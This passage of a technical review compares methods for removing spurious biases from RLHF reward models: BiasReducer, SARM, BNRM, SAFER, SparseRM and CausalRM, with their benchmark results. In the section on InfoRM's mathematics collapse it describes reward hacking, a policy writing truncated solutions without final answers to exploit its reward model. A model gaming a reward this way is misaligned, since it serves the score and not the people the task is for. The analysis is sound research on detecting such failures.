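BiasReducer first trains a sparse encoder and decoder on the difference between the two responses' representations in each of 53,678 preference pairs. Liu and colleagues assign one feature to each attribute in advance and train it to track a measurement of that attribute, such as the difference in word count. In an ordinary sparse autoencoder, people have to work out what each feature means after training. For most attributes, Liu and colleagues also use rewrites that increase or decrease the attribute to establish the feature's sign. A separate feature absorbs changes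 common to all rewrites.

Knowing which feature represents length doesn't reveal how the reward head uses length. The second step therefore measures how the whole representation varies with the feature's strength $z_a$ across the training responses:

$$C_a = \mathrm{Cov}(h, z_a)$$

The edit then reduces the head's weight along this *covariance direction*:

$$w_a(\lambda) = w - \lambda\,\frac{w^\top C_a}{C_a^\top C_a}\,C_a$$

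With the earlier head $w = (1, 0.5, 1)$ and $C_a = (0, 3, 4)$, setting $\lambda = 1$ gives $(1, -0.16, 0.12)$, the same head as in the projection example because the direction is the same. At $\lambda = 2$ the head becomes $(1, -0.82, -0.76)$, which penalizes the attribute as strongly as the original head rewarded it.

### The link to linear concept erasure

*Linear concept erasure* changes a representation so that no linear function of it can predict a chosen concept. This requires the covariance between the representation and the concept to be zero. LEACE, a 2023 method, rescales the representation so that every direction varies equally, then makes this covariance zero.

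BiasReducer applies the requirement only to the score. Since the score is linear in $h$,

$$\mathrm{Cov}(w_a^\top h,\, z_a) = w_a^\top C_a$$

which is zero at $\lambda = 1$. The score then has no linear correlation with the feature on the training responses. The representation still contains the attribute, and a different head could use it.

Null-space projection rests on the same mathematics. If $z_a$ is 1 for a share $q$ of the responses and 0 for the rest, then

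$$C_a = q(1-q)\,(\bar h_+ - \bar h_-)$$

This has the same direction as the difference of means and differs only in magnitude. With a linear head and the same examples, full projection and a BiasReducer edit with $\lambda = 1$ would therefore give identical scores. In practice, the two methods estimate their directions from different data. Projection uses matched pairs, which hold the content fixed, while BiasReducer computes its covariance from ordinary responses. If longer responses in the training data also tend to be more informative, $C_a$ will partly capture informativeness as well as length.

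This may be one reason the covariance direction has such a large effect. When Liu and colleagues edited along the feature's own decoder direction, accuracy on their three benchmarks rose by only 0.4 to 0.6 points, compared with 6.0 to 15.7 points for the covariance direction.

### Choosing the size and the target of the edit

For each attribute, BiasReducer tries several values of $\lambda$ and keeps the one that changes the scores most while lowering accuracy on 13,172 held-out preference pairs by no more than 2 points. This limits the loss of general accuracy, but it won't necessarily select $\lambda = 1$, where the correlation would disappear.

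The method then chooses which attributes to edit for a new dataset. It ranks them by how strongly the original score varies with each attribute and by how much each edit would change the scores, then adds the two ranks. One version, BiasReducer-S, applies only the top edit, while BiasReducer-M combines up to four. Neither requires preference labels for the new dataset, but both require a sample of its responses. A sample of 100 led to the same choice as the full set in 89% of trials. Developers don't have to say which of the seven biases matters, but the list is fixed in advance, as it is for attribute penalties.

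### BiasReducer's results

Liu and colleagues edited five reward models and compared them with versions fine-tuned by a procedure based on RRM, which borrows answers from other prompts. Arena-StyleConflict contains 1,000 pairs in which people preferred the shorter response, although the other was at least 1.3 times as long and used at least as much Markdown. JudgeBiasBench tests for superficial biases such as flattery and assertiveness. The table gives average accuracy.

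| Reward models | RM-Bench, Hard pairs | Arena-StyleConflict | JudgeBiasBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 52.5% | 32.8% | 67.0% |
| Fine-tuned with RRM | 56.8% | 37.6% | 71.6% |
| BiasReducer-S | 58.7% | 48.5% | 73.0% |
| BiasReducer-M | 60.8% | 50.8% | 73.9% |

BiasReducer-M had the highest average on all three benchmarks, although RRM did better on JudgeBiasBench with two of the five models. The gains depended on how the features were trained. When Liu and colleagues used an ordinary sparse autoencoder and matched its features to attributes afterward, the gains fell from 8.3, 18.0 and 6.9 points to 5.0, 7.4 and 1.1.

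The first two benchmarks can't distinguish removing a bias from reversing it. On both, the correct choice is always the response with less of some stylistic attribute, so a model that unfairly penalized that attribute would score well. Direct suppression made the Skywork model penalize the attribute in this way.

BiasReducer may sometimes overcorrect in the same way. For InternLM2-7B, a single edit raised Hard accuracy by 0.4 points at $\lambda = 0.5$, by 0.8 at $\lambda = 1$ and by 4.4 at the value the method chose. That value was probably well above 1, where the score becomes negatively correlated with the attribute. The 2-point limit on lost accuracy makes a severe reversal unlikely, but results on Easy and Normal pairs would be a much better check.

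Policy training provides some reassurance. Liu and colleagues trained two policies against the original Mistral-7B reward model and the version edited by BiasReducer-M. Claude Sonnet 5, a separate language model, rated the policies' answers for quality from 1 to 10 and for sycophancy, where lower is better.

| Policy | Reward model | Quality | Sycophancy | Average words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | None (before training) | 4.24 | 0.06 | 274 |
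| | Original | 4.29 | 0.08 | 331 |
| | Edited | 4.53 | 0.04 | 285 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | None (before training) | 3.85 | 0.06 | 301 |
| | Original | 4.02 | 0.11 | 318 |
| | Edited | 4.01 | 0.03 | 291 |

Policies trained against the edited model kept their answers close to the initial length, which suggests that the model neither rewarded nor penalized length strongly. Quality was higher with one policy and about the same with the other. Sycophancy also fell, even though projection had failed on user agreement. These two findings are compatible because the judge rated how sycophantic the answers were but didn't measure whether the policies still agreed with users who were right.

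## What do filtered representations reveal about the reward model?

Filtering can make a reward model easier to inspect, because there is less to explain when a representation has fewer active parts. But researchers use "interpretable" to mean several different properties, and most of the evidence is for the weaker ones. They can often give sparse features sensible names, but few experiments test whether a feature's name correctly predicts how it affects the score.

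### Three meanings of "interpretable"

- The geometry of the representation can flag unusual responses. An observer learns that a response is odd, but not why.
- Features can have names. An observer learns what kind of text activates a feature, such as refusals or worked calculations.
- A name can predict the effect of an intervention. If a feature represents formatting, removing it should change the scores of formatted responses and leave others alone. Sun and colleagues' edits to formatting features were a test of this kind.

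A feature's name can seem plausible and still be wrong. For example, someone might name a feature "helpfulness" because it is active on answers that end with an offer of further help, as helpful answers often do. But if adding the same offer to a useless answer activates the feature and raises the score, the feature represents a stock phrase.

With a linear reward head, the size of a feature's effect is easy to calculate. If a sparse autoencoder reconstructs the final hidden state $h$ from features with strengths $z_j$ and directions $v_j$, leaving an error $e$, then

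$$w^\top h = w^\top b + \sum_j z_j\,(w^\top v_j) + w^\top e$$

*reward-lens* (2026), a software library for inspecting reward models, computes the factor $w^\top v_j$ for every feature. A feature with strength 2 and a factor of 0.3 adds 0.6 to the score, so removing it lowers the score by exactly 0.6, regardless of how the feature is named. Checking the name requires testing whether the feature is active on the responses that the name describes and inactive on the rest. The last term, the reconstruction error, is a further limitation because a spurious signal could affect the score through it without appearing in any feature.

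### What geometry can flag

The main example of a representation with informative geometry is InfoRM's compressed space, where Miao and colleagues found outliers. A response's large distance from the others suggests that it is hacked, but doesn't show whether it repeats itself or refuses a harmless request.

*Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (2026) compares reward models before and after fine-tuning on narrow datasets, some harmful and one a harmless control about politeness in medicine. Fine-tuning shrank the spread of scores by a factor of three to six on every part of RewardBench 2, yet overall accuracy fell by less than 5.5 points. Accuracy doesn't measure this shrinkage, although smaller score gaps affect a policy much as a larger KL coefficient would.

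Scores also shrank after fine-tuning on the harmless data, so shrinkage alone is a poor warning of harmful training. The angle between the average representation and the reward head was more informative. An angle below 90° gives a positive score, and an angle above 90° gives a negative one. Fine-tuning moved both good and bad responses toward 90°, but only the harmful data reversed their order. Detecting this reversal requires knowing which responses are good, so the angles don't replace labeled examples.

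### Which features survive a bottleneck

In *Compression at a Cost*, Liu and Shukla trained reward models with an information bottleneck on safety preferences, using several values of $\beta$. They then trained sparse autoencoders on the representations just before and just after the bottleneck to track which nameable features survived. Spurious structures disappeared entirely, but safety-relevant features also weakened. On RewardBench, standard reward models had a higher mean score than the best bottleneck model.

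The 100% figure is hard to interpret because the published abstract omits the model names, the feature counts, and the criteria Liu and Shukla used to classify a structure as spurious. It would be surprising if every predictive spurious signal had vanished, because a bottleneck keeps strong predictors of the label unless $\beta$ is very high. The structures that vanished may have been weak or redundant predictors.

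It's also possible that the information survived in a form that the second autoencoder missed. An autoencoder learns features that help it reconstruct its input, so it might not learn a separate length feature if the compressed vector encodes length as a slight shift in many dimensions. Training a classifier to predict length from the compressed vector could test this more directly.

The weaker safety features are easier to explain, since the penalty applies to every feature regardless of its value. The lower RewardBench score differs from Miao and colleagues' results, in which InfoRM was slightly more accurate than standard models on other benchmarks. The training data may explain the difference, because a model that keeps only what predicts safety preferences could easily lose features it needs for judging chat or reasoning. Liu and Shukla describe the result as a specialized safety auditor.

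### SARM: a score built from sparse features

Instead of inspecting a finished reward model, one can build the sparse features into it. Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, do this with SARM, the Sparse Autoencoder-enhanced Reward Model:

1. Train a sparse autoencoder on the middle layer of a Llama-3 language model, using only the last token of each sentence. These tokens tend to summarize what came before. For the 8-billion-parameter model, the autoencoder has 65,536 features and keeps the 192 strongest.
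2. Discard the layers above the middle one and attach a linear reward head to the autoencoder's encoder.
3. Train the head and the remaining layers of the language model on preference pairs, while keeping the encoder fixed.

The score is then $r = \sum_i w_i z_i$, with no reconstruction error, because the head reads only the features.

SARM was no less accurate than established models. The larger version scored 73.6 on RewardBench 2, compared with 71.8 for a Skywork model with more parameters and 72.3 for GPT-4.1. Replacing the pretrained encoder with a randomly initialized layer lowered the score to 68.4. Almost half of that drop came from one of the six categories, which uses questions with several equally good answers. The experiments don't include an ordinary linear head at the same depth, so they don't establish whether sparsity itself helps.

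Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4o describe each feature after reading passages that activate it. The table shows four of the features.

| Description | Weight in the head ($\times 10^{-4}$) | A passage that activates the feature |
|---|---|---|
| Ethical considerations | $+7.06$ | An invitation to ask further questions |
| Calculations and programming | $+8.01$ | A sentence stating the final answer |
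| Derogatory and offensive | $-8.28$ | A joke about customers in a bar |
| Harmful actions and advice | $-8.77$ | An offer to steal credit card information |

The signs of the weights fit the descriptions, but the passages suggest that some names are wrong or incomplete. For example, the head rewards an invitation to ask more questions, which has nothing to do with ethics and resembles the polite phrases that Sun and colleagues treated as spurious. All three published passages for "calculations and programming" are concluding sentences. Two state an answer, and one sums up the benefits of some code, so the feature may respond to the end of a solution as much as to its technical content. The sentence about code also activates another feature, which GPT-4o describes as general advice.

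Reward training can also change what a feature responds to. The encoder stays fixed while the layers before it change, so its inputs drift away from those it learned to separate into concepts. Zhang and colleagues reduce this problem by waiting until reward training is finished to name the features. They acknowledge that the features still aren't guaranteed to match human concepts.

### Does changing a SARM feature do what its name predicts?

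Zhang and colleagues chose the feature most associated with preferred responses in RM-Bench's safety category and multiplied its weight in the head by a constant. On RewardBench 2, this clearly raised the scores of preferred responses to safety prompts and barely changed the distribution of all other scores.

Much of this intervention's result follows from arithmetic, because a larger positive weight raises the score of every response on which the feature is active. The experiment therefore shows that a feature common in good safety responses on one benchmark is also common in them on another, but it doesn't show why. Preferred responses to harmful requests are often refusals, so a feature for the standard wording of a refusal could produce the same shift.

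The comparison group can also hide side effects. It combines rejected safety responses with all responses to other prompts, which are much more numerous and could mask an increase in the scores of some bad safety responses. Needless refusals of harmless requests would make a better test. If the feature detects safe judgment, it should be inactive on these refusals, but if it detects refusal phrases, it would raise their scores.

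### BNRM: factors that can only add to the score

Duan, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling*, learn sparse factors together with the reward instead of training an autoencoder first. Their model, BNRM, gives each response 1,024 factors $\theta_k$ and multiplies them by weights $\Phi_k$ that are the same for all responses. Leaving out a constant, the score is

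$$r = \sum_k \theta_k \Phi_k, \qquad \theta_k \ge 0, \;\; \Phi_k \ge 0$$

Local sparsity means that only a few factors are active for any one response. Global sparsity means that many weights are close to zero, so their factors rarely matter.

As in InfoRM, the representation is random during training. For each factor, the network outputs the scale $\lambda$ and shape $\kappa$ of a Weibull distribution, which covers only positive numbers. It then draws a number $u$ uniformly between 0 and 1 and sets

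$$\theta = \lambda\,\big(-\ln(1-u)\big)^{1/\kappa}$$

With $\lambda = 0.5$, $\kappa = 2$ and $u = 0.5$, the factor is 0.42. If the scale is zero, the factor is zero for every draw. The weights $\Phi$ are random in the same way. The total loss is the Bradley-Terry loss plus two KL penalties, one for the factors and one for the weights, each multiplied by $\eta = 0.00001$.

Duan and colleagues argue that global sparsity removes spurious correlations by driving the weights of spurious factors toward zero. But their objective, like InfoRM's, can't distinguish a spurious factor from a good reason if both predict the labels. The penalties may not produce the sparsity, because they pull each factor and weight toward an exponential distribution with mean 1, and a value fixed at zero has infinite KL divergence from that distribution. The zeros more likely come from the network's ReLU units, which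 replace negative outputs with zero.

### BNRM's accuracy

Duan and colleagues trained reward models from Gemma-2B-it, a small chat model, on 40,000 preference pairs. The table shows accuracy except in the last row, which gives the correlation between score and length on RM-Bench's Hard pairs.

| Measure | Standard model | BNRM |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out pairs from the training source | 68.8% | 74.2% |
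| RewardBench | 64.5% | 72.5% |
| RM-Bench, Easy pairs | 76.4% | 82.9% |
| RM-Bench, Hard pairs | 33.6% | 36.3% |
| Correlation with length | 0.488 | 0.123 |

InfoRM scored 71.6% on the held-out pairs and 71.2% on RewardBench, so BNRM did somewhat better on both.

The accuracy figures don't support the conclusion that BNRM ignores length, despite the much lower correlation. The gap between Easy and Hard pairs, which measures reliance on style, grew from 42.8 to 46.6 points. BNRM still chose the worse, more elaborate response in nearly two thirds of the Hard pairs. Most of its overall gain on RM-Bench came from safety prompts, where accuracy rose from 75.1% to 86.5%. High scores for short refusals could therefore account for part of the lower correlation.

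The published policy results also overstate the gain. Duan and colleagues report that reinforcement learning with BNRM raised Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's average accuracy from 62.83% to 74.98%. But the eight benchmark scores listed for the original policy average 67.5%, and the 62.83% figure comes from DIR's experiments on nine benchmarks. The gain is therefore about 7.5 points, 4.9 of them from TriviaQA. The same recalculation reduces a second policy's reported gain from 6.57 points to 0.2.

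### What BNRM's factors mean

GPT-5 named some of BNRM's factors based on the responses that activate them most. One of the 20 factors with the largest weights represents step-by-step instructional writing, with numbered steps, bullet lists and subheadings. GPT-5 described it as capturing this style more than factual depth or correctness. The names thus show that the model rewards a stylistic signal that global sparsity was supposed to suppress.

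The name of factor 343 is also misleading about its effect on the score. GPT-5 calls it "Safety Misfire / Low-Quality Reply", but factors in BNRM can only add to the score, so this one cannot penalize bad replies as its name suggests. The response that activates it most refuses to explain how to blow up a balloon. The factor's strength for that response is 0.97 and its weight is 0.0302, so it raises the score of the needless refusal by 0.029.

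The confusion may have arisen because GPT-5 was told that a factor's weight wasn't enough to decide whether it represented good or bad behavior, and that it should infer this from the examples. That is reasonable for judging the responses themselves, but more of any factor with a positive weight raises the reward model's score.

Duan and colleagues also compared the factors from five training runs that differed in random seed, language model or data. They report that BNRM consistently recovers seven groups of factors, such as safety refusals and step-by-step guidance, but only four of the seven appear in every run in their table. The groups also overlap: in one run, factor 823 belongs to both the group for safety refusals and the group for compliance with unsafe requests. This factor probably activates on dangerous topics, whether or not the response is safe.

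### SAFER: comparing preferred and rejected responses

With thousands of features, researchers need some way to decide which ones to examine. Shi, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *SAFER*, compare how active each feature is in preferred and rejected responses. They trained reward models on about 102,000 safety preference pairs and a sparse autoencoder with 16,384 features on the models' activations. For each feature, they add up its strength at the ends of sentences across all preferred responses, giving $h^+$, and across all rejected ones, giving $h^-$. The feature's score is

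$$s = \frac{h^+ - h^-}{h^+ + h^- + C}$$

where $C$ is the average of $h^+ + h^-$ over all features. This constant keeps rare features from getting extreme scores. If $C = 20$, a feature with totals of 30 and 10 scores 0.33. A rare feature with totals of 0.3 and 0.1 has the same ratio but scores only 0.01.

GPT-4o rated the top features from 1 to 5 for relevance to safety, since a feature can show a large difference without being relevant, and Shi and colleagues kept the 32 rated 5. On a random sample of 500 features, GPT-4o's rating matched the human one in over 80% of cases and never differed by more than 2 points. This is good evidence that people and GPT-4o agree on which features concern safety, but it doesn't test whether they understand how the reward model uses those features.

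GPT-4o describes the top-ranked feature as capturing content that engages in or promotes harmful, explicit or discriminatory material, yet its score of $+0.59$ means it is more active in the preferred responses. This may be because a good refusal often names the harmful act it declines to help with. If so, the feature represents the topic and not the response's attitude toward it.

Shi and colleagues used the 32 features to rank preference pairs by how much safer the preferred response looks than the rejected one. They divided each response's feature total by its length so that longer responses wouldn't count as safer just for being longer. Reversing the labels of a small share of the highest-ranked pairs made newly trained reward models much worse on safety but barely affected their accuracy on chat. Removing the lowest-ranked pairs improved safety. The features as a group can therefore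 be used to find pairs that matter for safety, but the experiment changes the training data and can't confirm what any single feature means.

### SparseRM: directions without names

*SparseRM* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) selects features by a similar comparison but uses them to build a lightweight reward model. It leaves the language model unchanged and applies a public sparse autoencoder to activations from a single layer to identify which features are active in each response. For each feature, it subtracts the share of rejected responses in which the feature is active from the share of preferred responses in which it is active. It keeps the 128 features with the most positive differences and the 128 with the most negative.

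The reward head takes as input the inner products of the hidden state with these features' 256 directions, rather than the features' strengths, and a small neural network turns them into a score. This network has about 130,000 trainable parameters, compared with 39 million or more for the other reward models tested. The table shows accuracy with Gemma-2-9B-it for different inputs to the head.

| Input | SafeRLHF | Red-Teaming | TruthfulQA |
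|---|---|---|---|
| Full hidden state | 94.7% | 90.3% | 93.6% |
| Selected directions | 94.4% | 90.2% | 93.6% |
| Random directions | 93.0% | 88.0% | 90.7% |
| Strengths of selected features | 92.4% | 88.4% | 91.4% |

The selected directions preserve almost all the accuracy of the full hidden state, but random directions are only 1.4 to 2.9 points less accurate. High accuracy is therefore weak evidence that the selected directions represent meaningful reasons for a preference.

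Liu and colleagues call the directions interpretable, but the main paper doesn't name them or test what individual ones do. Feature names from the autoencoder wouldn't necessarily apply, because the hidden state's inner product with a feature's direction can be large when the feature is inactive. Suppose a feature for honesty is inactive, another feature has strength 5, and the inner product of their directions is 0.3. The hidden state's inner product with the honesty direction is then 1.5. Because of the small network, the effect of one direction on the score can also depend on the others.

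Liu and colleagues also used the reward models to filter training pairs for a policy. The resulting policies did slightly better with SparseRM than with the full hidden state, by 1.2 points on SafeRLHF, 0.9 on Red-Teaming and 0.3 on TruthfulQA. Liu and colleagues attribute this to features that remain stable when the data changes. This is plausible, but the differences are small, and each result comes from the best of several training checkpoints.

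### Features that separate good from bad for the wrong reason

Selecting features by comparing successful and unsuccessful responses can favor any feature that correlates with success. *Reward-Informed Sparse Autoencoders and the Solution-Completeness Confound* (2026) examines this problem in reasoning. Its method collects solutions that a language model wrote during reinforcement learning and labels those with a high reward as good reasoning and those with a low reward as bad. It then trains an ordinary sparse autoencoder on the activations, so the reward affects only the choice of data.

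Solutions that earn a reward have usually reached an answer, while failed ones may break off early. A feature that distinguishes the two groups may therefore detect a finished solution instead of sound reasoning. Suppose 95% of good solutions and 60% of bad ones state a final answer, while 30% of good solutions and 10% of bad ones check an intermediate step. SparseRM's measure would give a feature for final answers 0.35 and a feature for checking 0.20. Someone reading the top-ranked features might well name the final-answer feature "correct reasoning". SARM's feature for calculations, with its concluding sentences, could be an example.

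Comparing complete correct solutions with complete wrong ones, or removing the final sentence from both, could separate the two explanations. Similar controls would help with SAFER's features, for instance comparing safe and unsafe responses that discuss the same dangerous topic in similar words.

### Names assigned before training

Developers can decide in advance what each part of the representation should mean, so they don't have to name features afterward. In *Interpretable Reward Modeling with Active Concept Bottlenecks*, the reward model predicts human-interpretable concepts and computes the reward from them. To reduce annotators' work, the method requests only the concept labels that should be most informative.

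Labels chosen in advance can also mislead. ArmoRM, a public reward model, has 19 output heads with labels such as helpfulness, safety and honesty, and combines their outputs into a single score. *Do reward models encode what their labels claim*, an audit published on the forum LessWrong, tested the heads on three datasets. On Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, only one head predicted human judgments better than chance. On RewardBench and HelpSteer2, which are more structured, 17 or 18 did. The audit concludes that whether a labeled head is interpretable depends on the evaluation as well as the model.

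The result on Anthropic's data is very poor. At the usual 5% significance level, about one of 19 useless heads would pass by luck. But how well a head predicts which response people prefer overall doesn't show whether it measures the quality in its label. A head could measure honesty accurately and still fail to predict preferences if annotators mostly chose for other reasons. The 17 or 18 successful heads, meanwhile, might all measure the same general impression of quality despite their different labels. A more direct way to test an honesty head would be to make an answer dishonest without changing its length or tone, and check that this head's output falls while most of the others stay the same.

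## Which filters hold up when tested side by side?

CausalRM came first in the most direct comparison of these filters, but its own developers ran that comparison. Yang and colleagues tested it against a standard reward model, GoalRM (the contrastive method) and InfoRM (the information bottleneck), all built on the same language models. CausalRM had the highest average accuracy and produced the best policies. Most surprisingly, InfoRM ranked preference pairs about as accurately as the standard model, yet the policy trained against it lost much of its ability to solve math problems.

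### Similar accuracy, very different policies

For mathematics, Yang and colleagues used Qwen2.5-Math-7B as both the reward models' backbone and the starting policy. For dialogue, they used a version of Qwen2.5-7B they had fine-tuned on example conversations. The table gives average percentages over three runs of each experiment. The in-distribution problems come from GSM8K and MATH, and the out-of-distribution (OOD) problems from five other sets.

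| Reward model | Pairwise accuracy, OOD mathematics | Pairwise accuracy, OOD dialogue | Policy's accuracy, in-distribution mathematics | Policy's accuracy, OOD mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | – | – | 66.9 | 80.0 |
| Standard | 83.0 | 59.7 | 67.8 | 83.1 |
| GoalRM | 82.2 | 60.7 | 72.5 | 88.5 |
| InfoRM | 82.5 | 59.8 | 48.0 | 49.9 |
| CausalRM | 85.6 | 62.3 | 74.0 | 89.6 |

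On out-of-distribution pairs from five mathematics sets, the standard reward model, GoalRM and InfoRM scored within 0.8 points of one another. The policies trained with them had accuracies ranging from 49.9% to 88.5% on problems from the same sets.

A reward model with higher pairwise accuracy can produce a worse policy. On pairs from MATH, the standard model was the most accurate of the four, at 60.2%, and GoalRM was the least accurate, at 56.2%. But training with the standard model made the policy worse at MATH problems, while training with GoalRM improved it from 53.3% to 55.6%.

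Average in-distribution accuracy ranked the four models in the same order as their policies, but it did not predict the collapse. InfoRM was only 1.8 points behind the standard model on these pairs, while its policy was 19.8 points behind.

One likely reason is that the pairs don't resemble what the policy writes. The OOD solutions came from CodeLlama-7B, an older coding model. During reinforcement learning, a policy can drift toward answers unlike any in the pairs, such as a solution that stops before stating its result.

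A more targeted test, described earlier, changed correct final answers to wrong ones. This lowered the score in 86.1% of cases with CausalRM, 70.1% with GoalRM, 65.0% with the standard model and 29.1% with InfoRM. The models' policies ranked in the same order, though with four models this had a 1 in 24 chance of happening by luck. InfoRM's weakness is much clearer in this test than in its pairwise accuracy.

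CausalRM's lead in pairwise accuracy was uneven. It beat the standard model by 6.3 points on algebra222 and 5.4 on GSM-Hard, but the two differed by at most a point on the other three out-of-distribution sets. In dialogue, most of the gain came from TruthfulQA, where accuracy rose from 58.5% to 66.2%. The two models were practically tied on MT-Bench and on SHP, a set of preferences from Reddit.

### The planted phrase

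The test with the phrase "Sure, here is the response:" measures how easily each reward model learns a meaningless cue. In training, 80% of preferred and 20% of rejected responses began with the phrase, but in testing, 30% of both did. Yang and colleagues had fine-tuned the dialogue model beforehand on answers that usually began with it. The table compares each model's accuracy with that of the same design trained on clean data.

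| Reward model | In-distribution accuracy | Drop, in distribution | Drop, out of distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 59.2% | 11.4 points | 5.8 points |
| GoalRM | 62.2% | 8.9 points | 3.8 points |
| InfoRM | 66.8% | 4.0 points | 2.5 points |
| CausalRM | 70.6% | 1.7 points | 1.1 points |

A short calculation helps to interpret these drops. If the experimenters added the phrase to each test response independently, exactly one response has it in 42% of pairs. In half of those pairs, it is the rejected one. Suppose a model normally has an accuracy of 70.6%, like the standard model on clean data, but picks the response with the phrase whenever only one has it. Its accuracy would be

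$$0.21 \times 1 + 0.21 \times 0 + 0.58 \times 0.706 = 0.62$$

The standard model did worse than this, so it must also have become worse at judging content. This makes sense because when only one response in a training pair had the phrase, that response was preferred 94% of the time. A model that relied on the phrase would have made few errors on those pairs and so had little left to learn from them.

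GoalRM's accuracy matches what the same calculation gives for a model that relies entirely on the phrase. That fits the earlier concern about contrasting preferred with rejected responses, which strengthens any feature that separates them.

InfoRM's small drop is harder to explain. Under the condition derived earlier, a bottleneck with $\beta = 0.1$ keeps a feature if annotators favor it more than 65.8% of the time, so it should easily have kept the phrase. But the result is probably real, because a different team found the same pattern. In *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance*, InfoRM was more accurate than the standard model in all nine settings of the test that adds a flattering phrase to rejected responses.

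Yang and colleagues also tried two methods that target a named attribute. ODIN scored 66.7% on the in-distribution test and the MMD penalty scored 67.1%, so targeting the phrase gave them no clear advantage over InfoRM. Yang and colleagues don't state whether they used the conditional or unconditional MMD penalty, and the two behaved very differently in the original experiments.

As with the earlier sycophancy experiments, resisting a fixed phrase doesn't show that a model would resist real flattery.

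### Sensitivity to length

Yang and colleagues tested how much the average score for preferred mathematics solutions varied with length. The standard deviation across length groups was 0.03 for CausalRM, 0.09 for the MMD penalty and 0.12 for ODIN, although the last two explicitly target length. It was 0.14 for a version of CausalRM with a single latent, which is essentially InfoRM. The baselines tended to give longer solutions lower scores.

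CausalRM's scores clearly varied least with length, but the test can't show how much of the other models' variation is length bias. Harder problems usually need longer solutions, and a reward model may be less confident about those solutions. Its scores would then fall with length even if it ignored length itself. Comparing short and long correct solutions to the same problem would remove this confound.

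### Three judges of the dialogue policies

Dialogue has no answer key, so Yang and colleagues asked Qwen3-Max, a large language model, to compare responses from the policies. They repeated the comparisons with two other judges. The table shows the percentage of comparisons that CausalRM's policy won minus the percentage it lost, first in distribution and then out of distribution, so a smaller margin means a stronger opponent.

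| Opponent's reward model | Qwen3-Max | DeepSeek-V3.2 | Kimi-k2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 42.7 / 35.2 | 38.5 / 34.5 | 30.8 / 36.1 |
| GoalRM | 26.2 / 13.8 | 21.8 / 11.9 | 29.6 / 9.3 |
| InfoRM | 28.6 / 19.2 | 38.9 / 25.1 | 23.3 / 7.5 |

CausalRM's policy ranked first with all three judges. GoalRM's came second with Qwen3-Max and DeepSeek-V3.2, and InfoRM's came second with Kimi-k2.5. InfoRM's policy usually did better against CausalRM's than the standard model's policy did, so InfoRM shows no sign of a collapse in dialogue.

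Agreement among judges makes it less likely that the result reflects one model's bias, but language models can share a bias toward longer or more polished answers. The judges' instructions didn't mention length, and Yang and colleagues don't report how long the policies' answers were.

Their statistical analysis also doesn't match these results. They resampled the judgments and estimated a 95% confidence interval of 17.2 to 27.7 points for the margin over the standard model, but the smallest margin on any of the six dialogue benchmarks in their main results is 28.2 points. The interval must therefore come from different judgments or a different calculation. It still favors CausalRM, as do the intervals for the other opponents, but the size of the advantage is uncertain.

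### Why did InfoRM's policy collapse in mathematics?

Yang and colleagues found that, as training progressed, the policy often wrote truncated solutions without the final answer in the required box. The evaluation counts a solution without a boxed answer as wrong, so the low scores partly reflect missing answers rather than bad mathematics. Yang and colleagues don't report how many solutions lacked an answer.

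Changing the final answer moved the score from InfoRM's reward model in the right direction less than 30% of the time, so a policy could probably leave the answer out without losing much reward. If the model also gave short solutions higher scores, stopping early would have increased the reward. This explains how the policy exploited the reward, but not why the reward model was so insensitive to the answer.

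The task may partly explain why InfoRM failed on mathematics. Miao and colleagues, who developed InfoRM, trained and tested it on dialogue, and the policy trained with it also did reasonably well on dialogue in this comparison. In mathematics, a single number can decide whether a long solution is right. But the task can't be the whole explanation, because the other three reward models were given the same solutions and didn't fail in this way.

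The **strength of the bottleneck** is the most plausible explanation. Yang and colleagues used $\beta = 0.1$, which had worked best in InfoRM's dialogue experiments, while the equivalent weight in CausalRM was 0.001. A 7-billion-parameter reward model often can't distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones on difficult problems, so its internal estimate of correctness is noisy. On MATH pairs, even the standard model was right only 60.2% of the time. In the simple case analyzed earlier, a feature that predicts the label this weakly disappears at $\beta = 0.1$ but survives at 0.001.

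CausalRM's single-latent ablation could have tested this if it had kept the lower weight. But its results are identical to InfoRM's, so Yang and colleagues probably reused the InfoRM run. We therefore don't know how a smaller $\beta$ would affect InfoRM in mathematics.

The published reinforcement learning settings don't include a weight for a KL penalty on the policy. If Yang and colleagues used none, nothing held InfoRM's policy or any of the others close to the starting model. A missing penalty could have made the collapse worse, but it can't explain why only InfoRM collapsed.

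It's also unclear whether a penalty would have helped. Using Qwen2.5-7B, Miao and colleagues compared InfoRM with IBL, the penalty on unusual representations, to plain InfoRM and to InfoRM with a KL penalty. On harmlessness prompts, the IBL version beat plain InfoRM by 15.2 points and the KL version by 4.1, so the KL penalty apparently helped. On helpfulness prompts, the IBL version beat plain InfoRM by 3.4 points and the KL version by 34.2, so the KL penalty apparently did a lot of harm.

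Miao and colleagues now recommend combining InfoRM with IBL, but Yang and colleagues describe only the bottleneck. IBL would have discouraged truncated solutions if their representations lay far from those of the starting policy's solutions, but nobody knows whether they did. Miao and colleagues' outlier measure, MOP, could have shown this during training, and the experimenters might then have stopped early.

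### Do other comparisons give the same ranking?

*Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* compares DIR with InfoRM and several methods that target length, using two 8-billion-parameter Llama policies. The policies trained with InfoRM didn't collapse. On GSM8K, the one that started from Llama3.1-8B-Instruct scored 83.78%, compared with 83.93% before training. But the training prompts were general instructions, and training updated small added matrices instead of all the policy's weights. Both choices probably gave the policy less opportunity to exploit weaknesses in how the reward model scores math.

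InfoRM nevertheless ranked low in the published averages. Across nine benchmarks, both of its policies scored slightly below their starting models. With Llama3.1-8B-Instruct, this low ranking depends entirely on TriviaQA, the set of factual questions behind much of DIR's own gain. InfoRM's policy scored 30.56% there, while those trained with the other methods scored between 47.20% and 55.86%. The average of the other eight benchmarks gives a different picture:

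| Reward used to train Llama3.1-8B-Instruct | All nine benchmarks | Without TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 62.83% | 66.60% |
| Standard (Skywork) | 63.31% | 65.10% |
| Standard with a length penalty | 61.36% | 63.13% |
| ALBM, a length-debiasing method | 63.92% | 65.40% |
| InfoRM | 62.80% | 66.83% |
| DIR | 66.20% | 67.49% |

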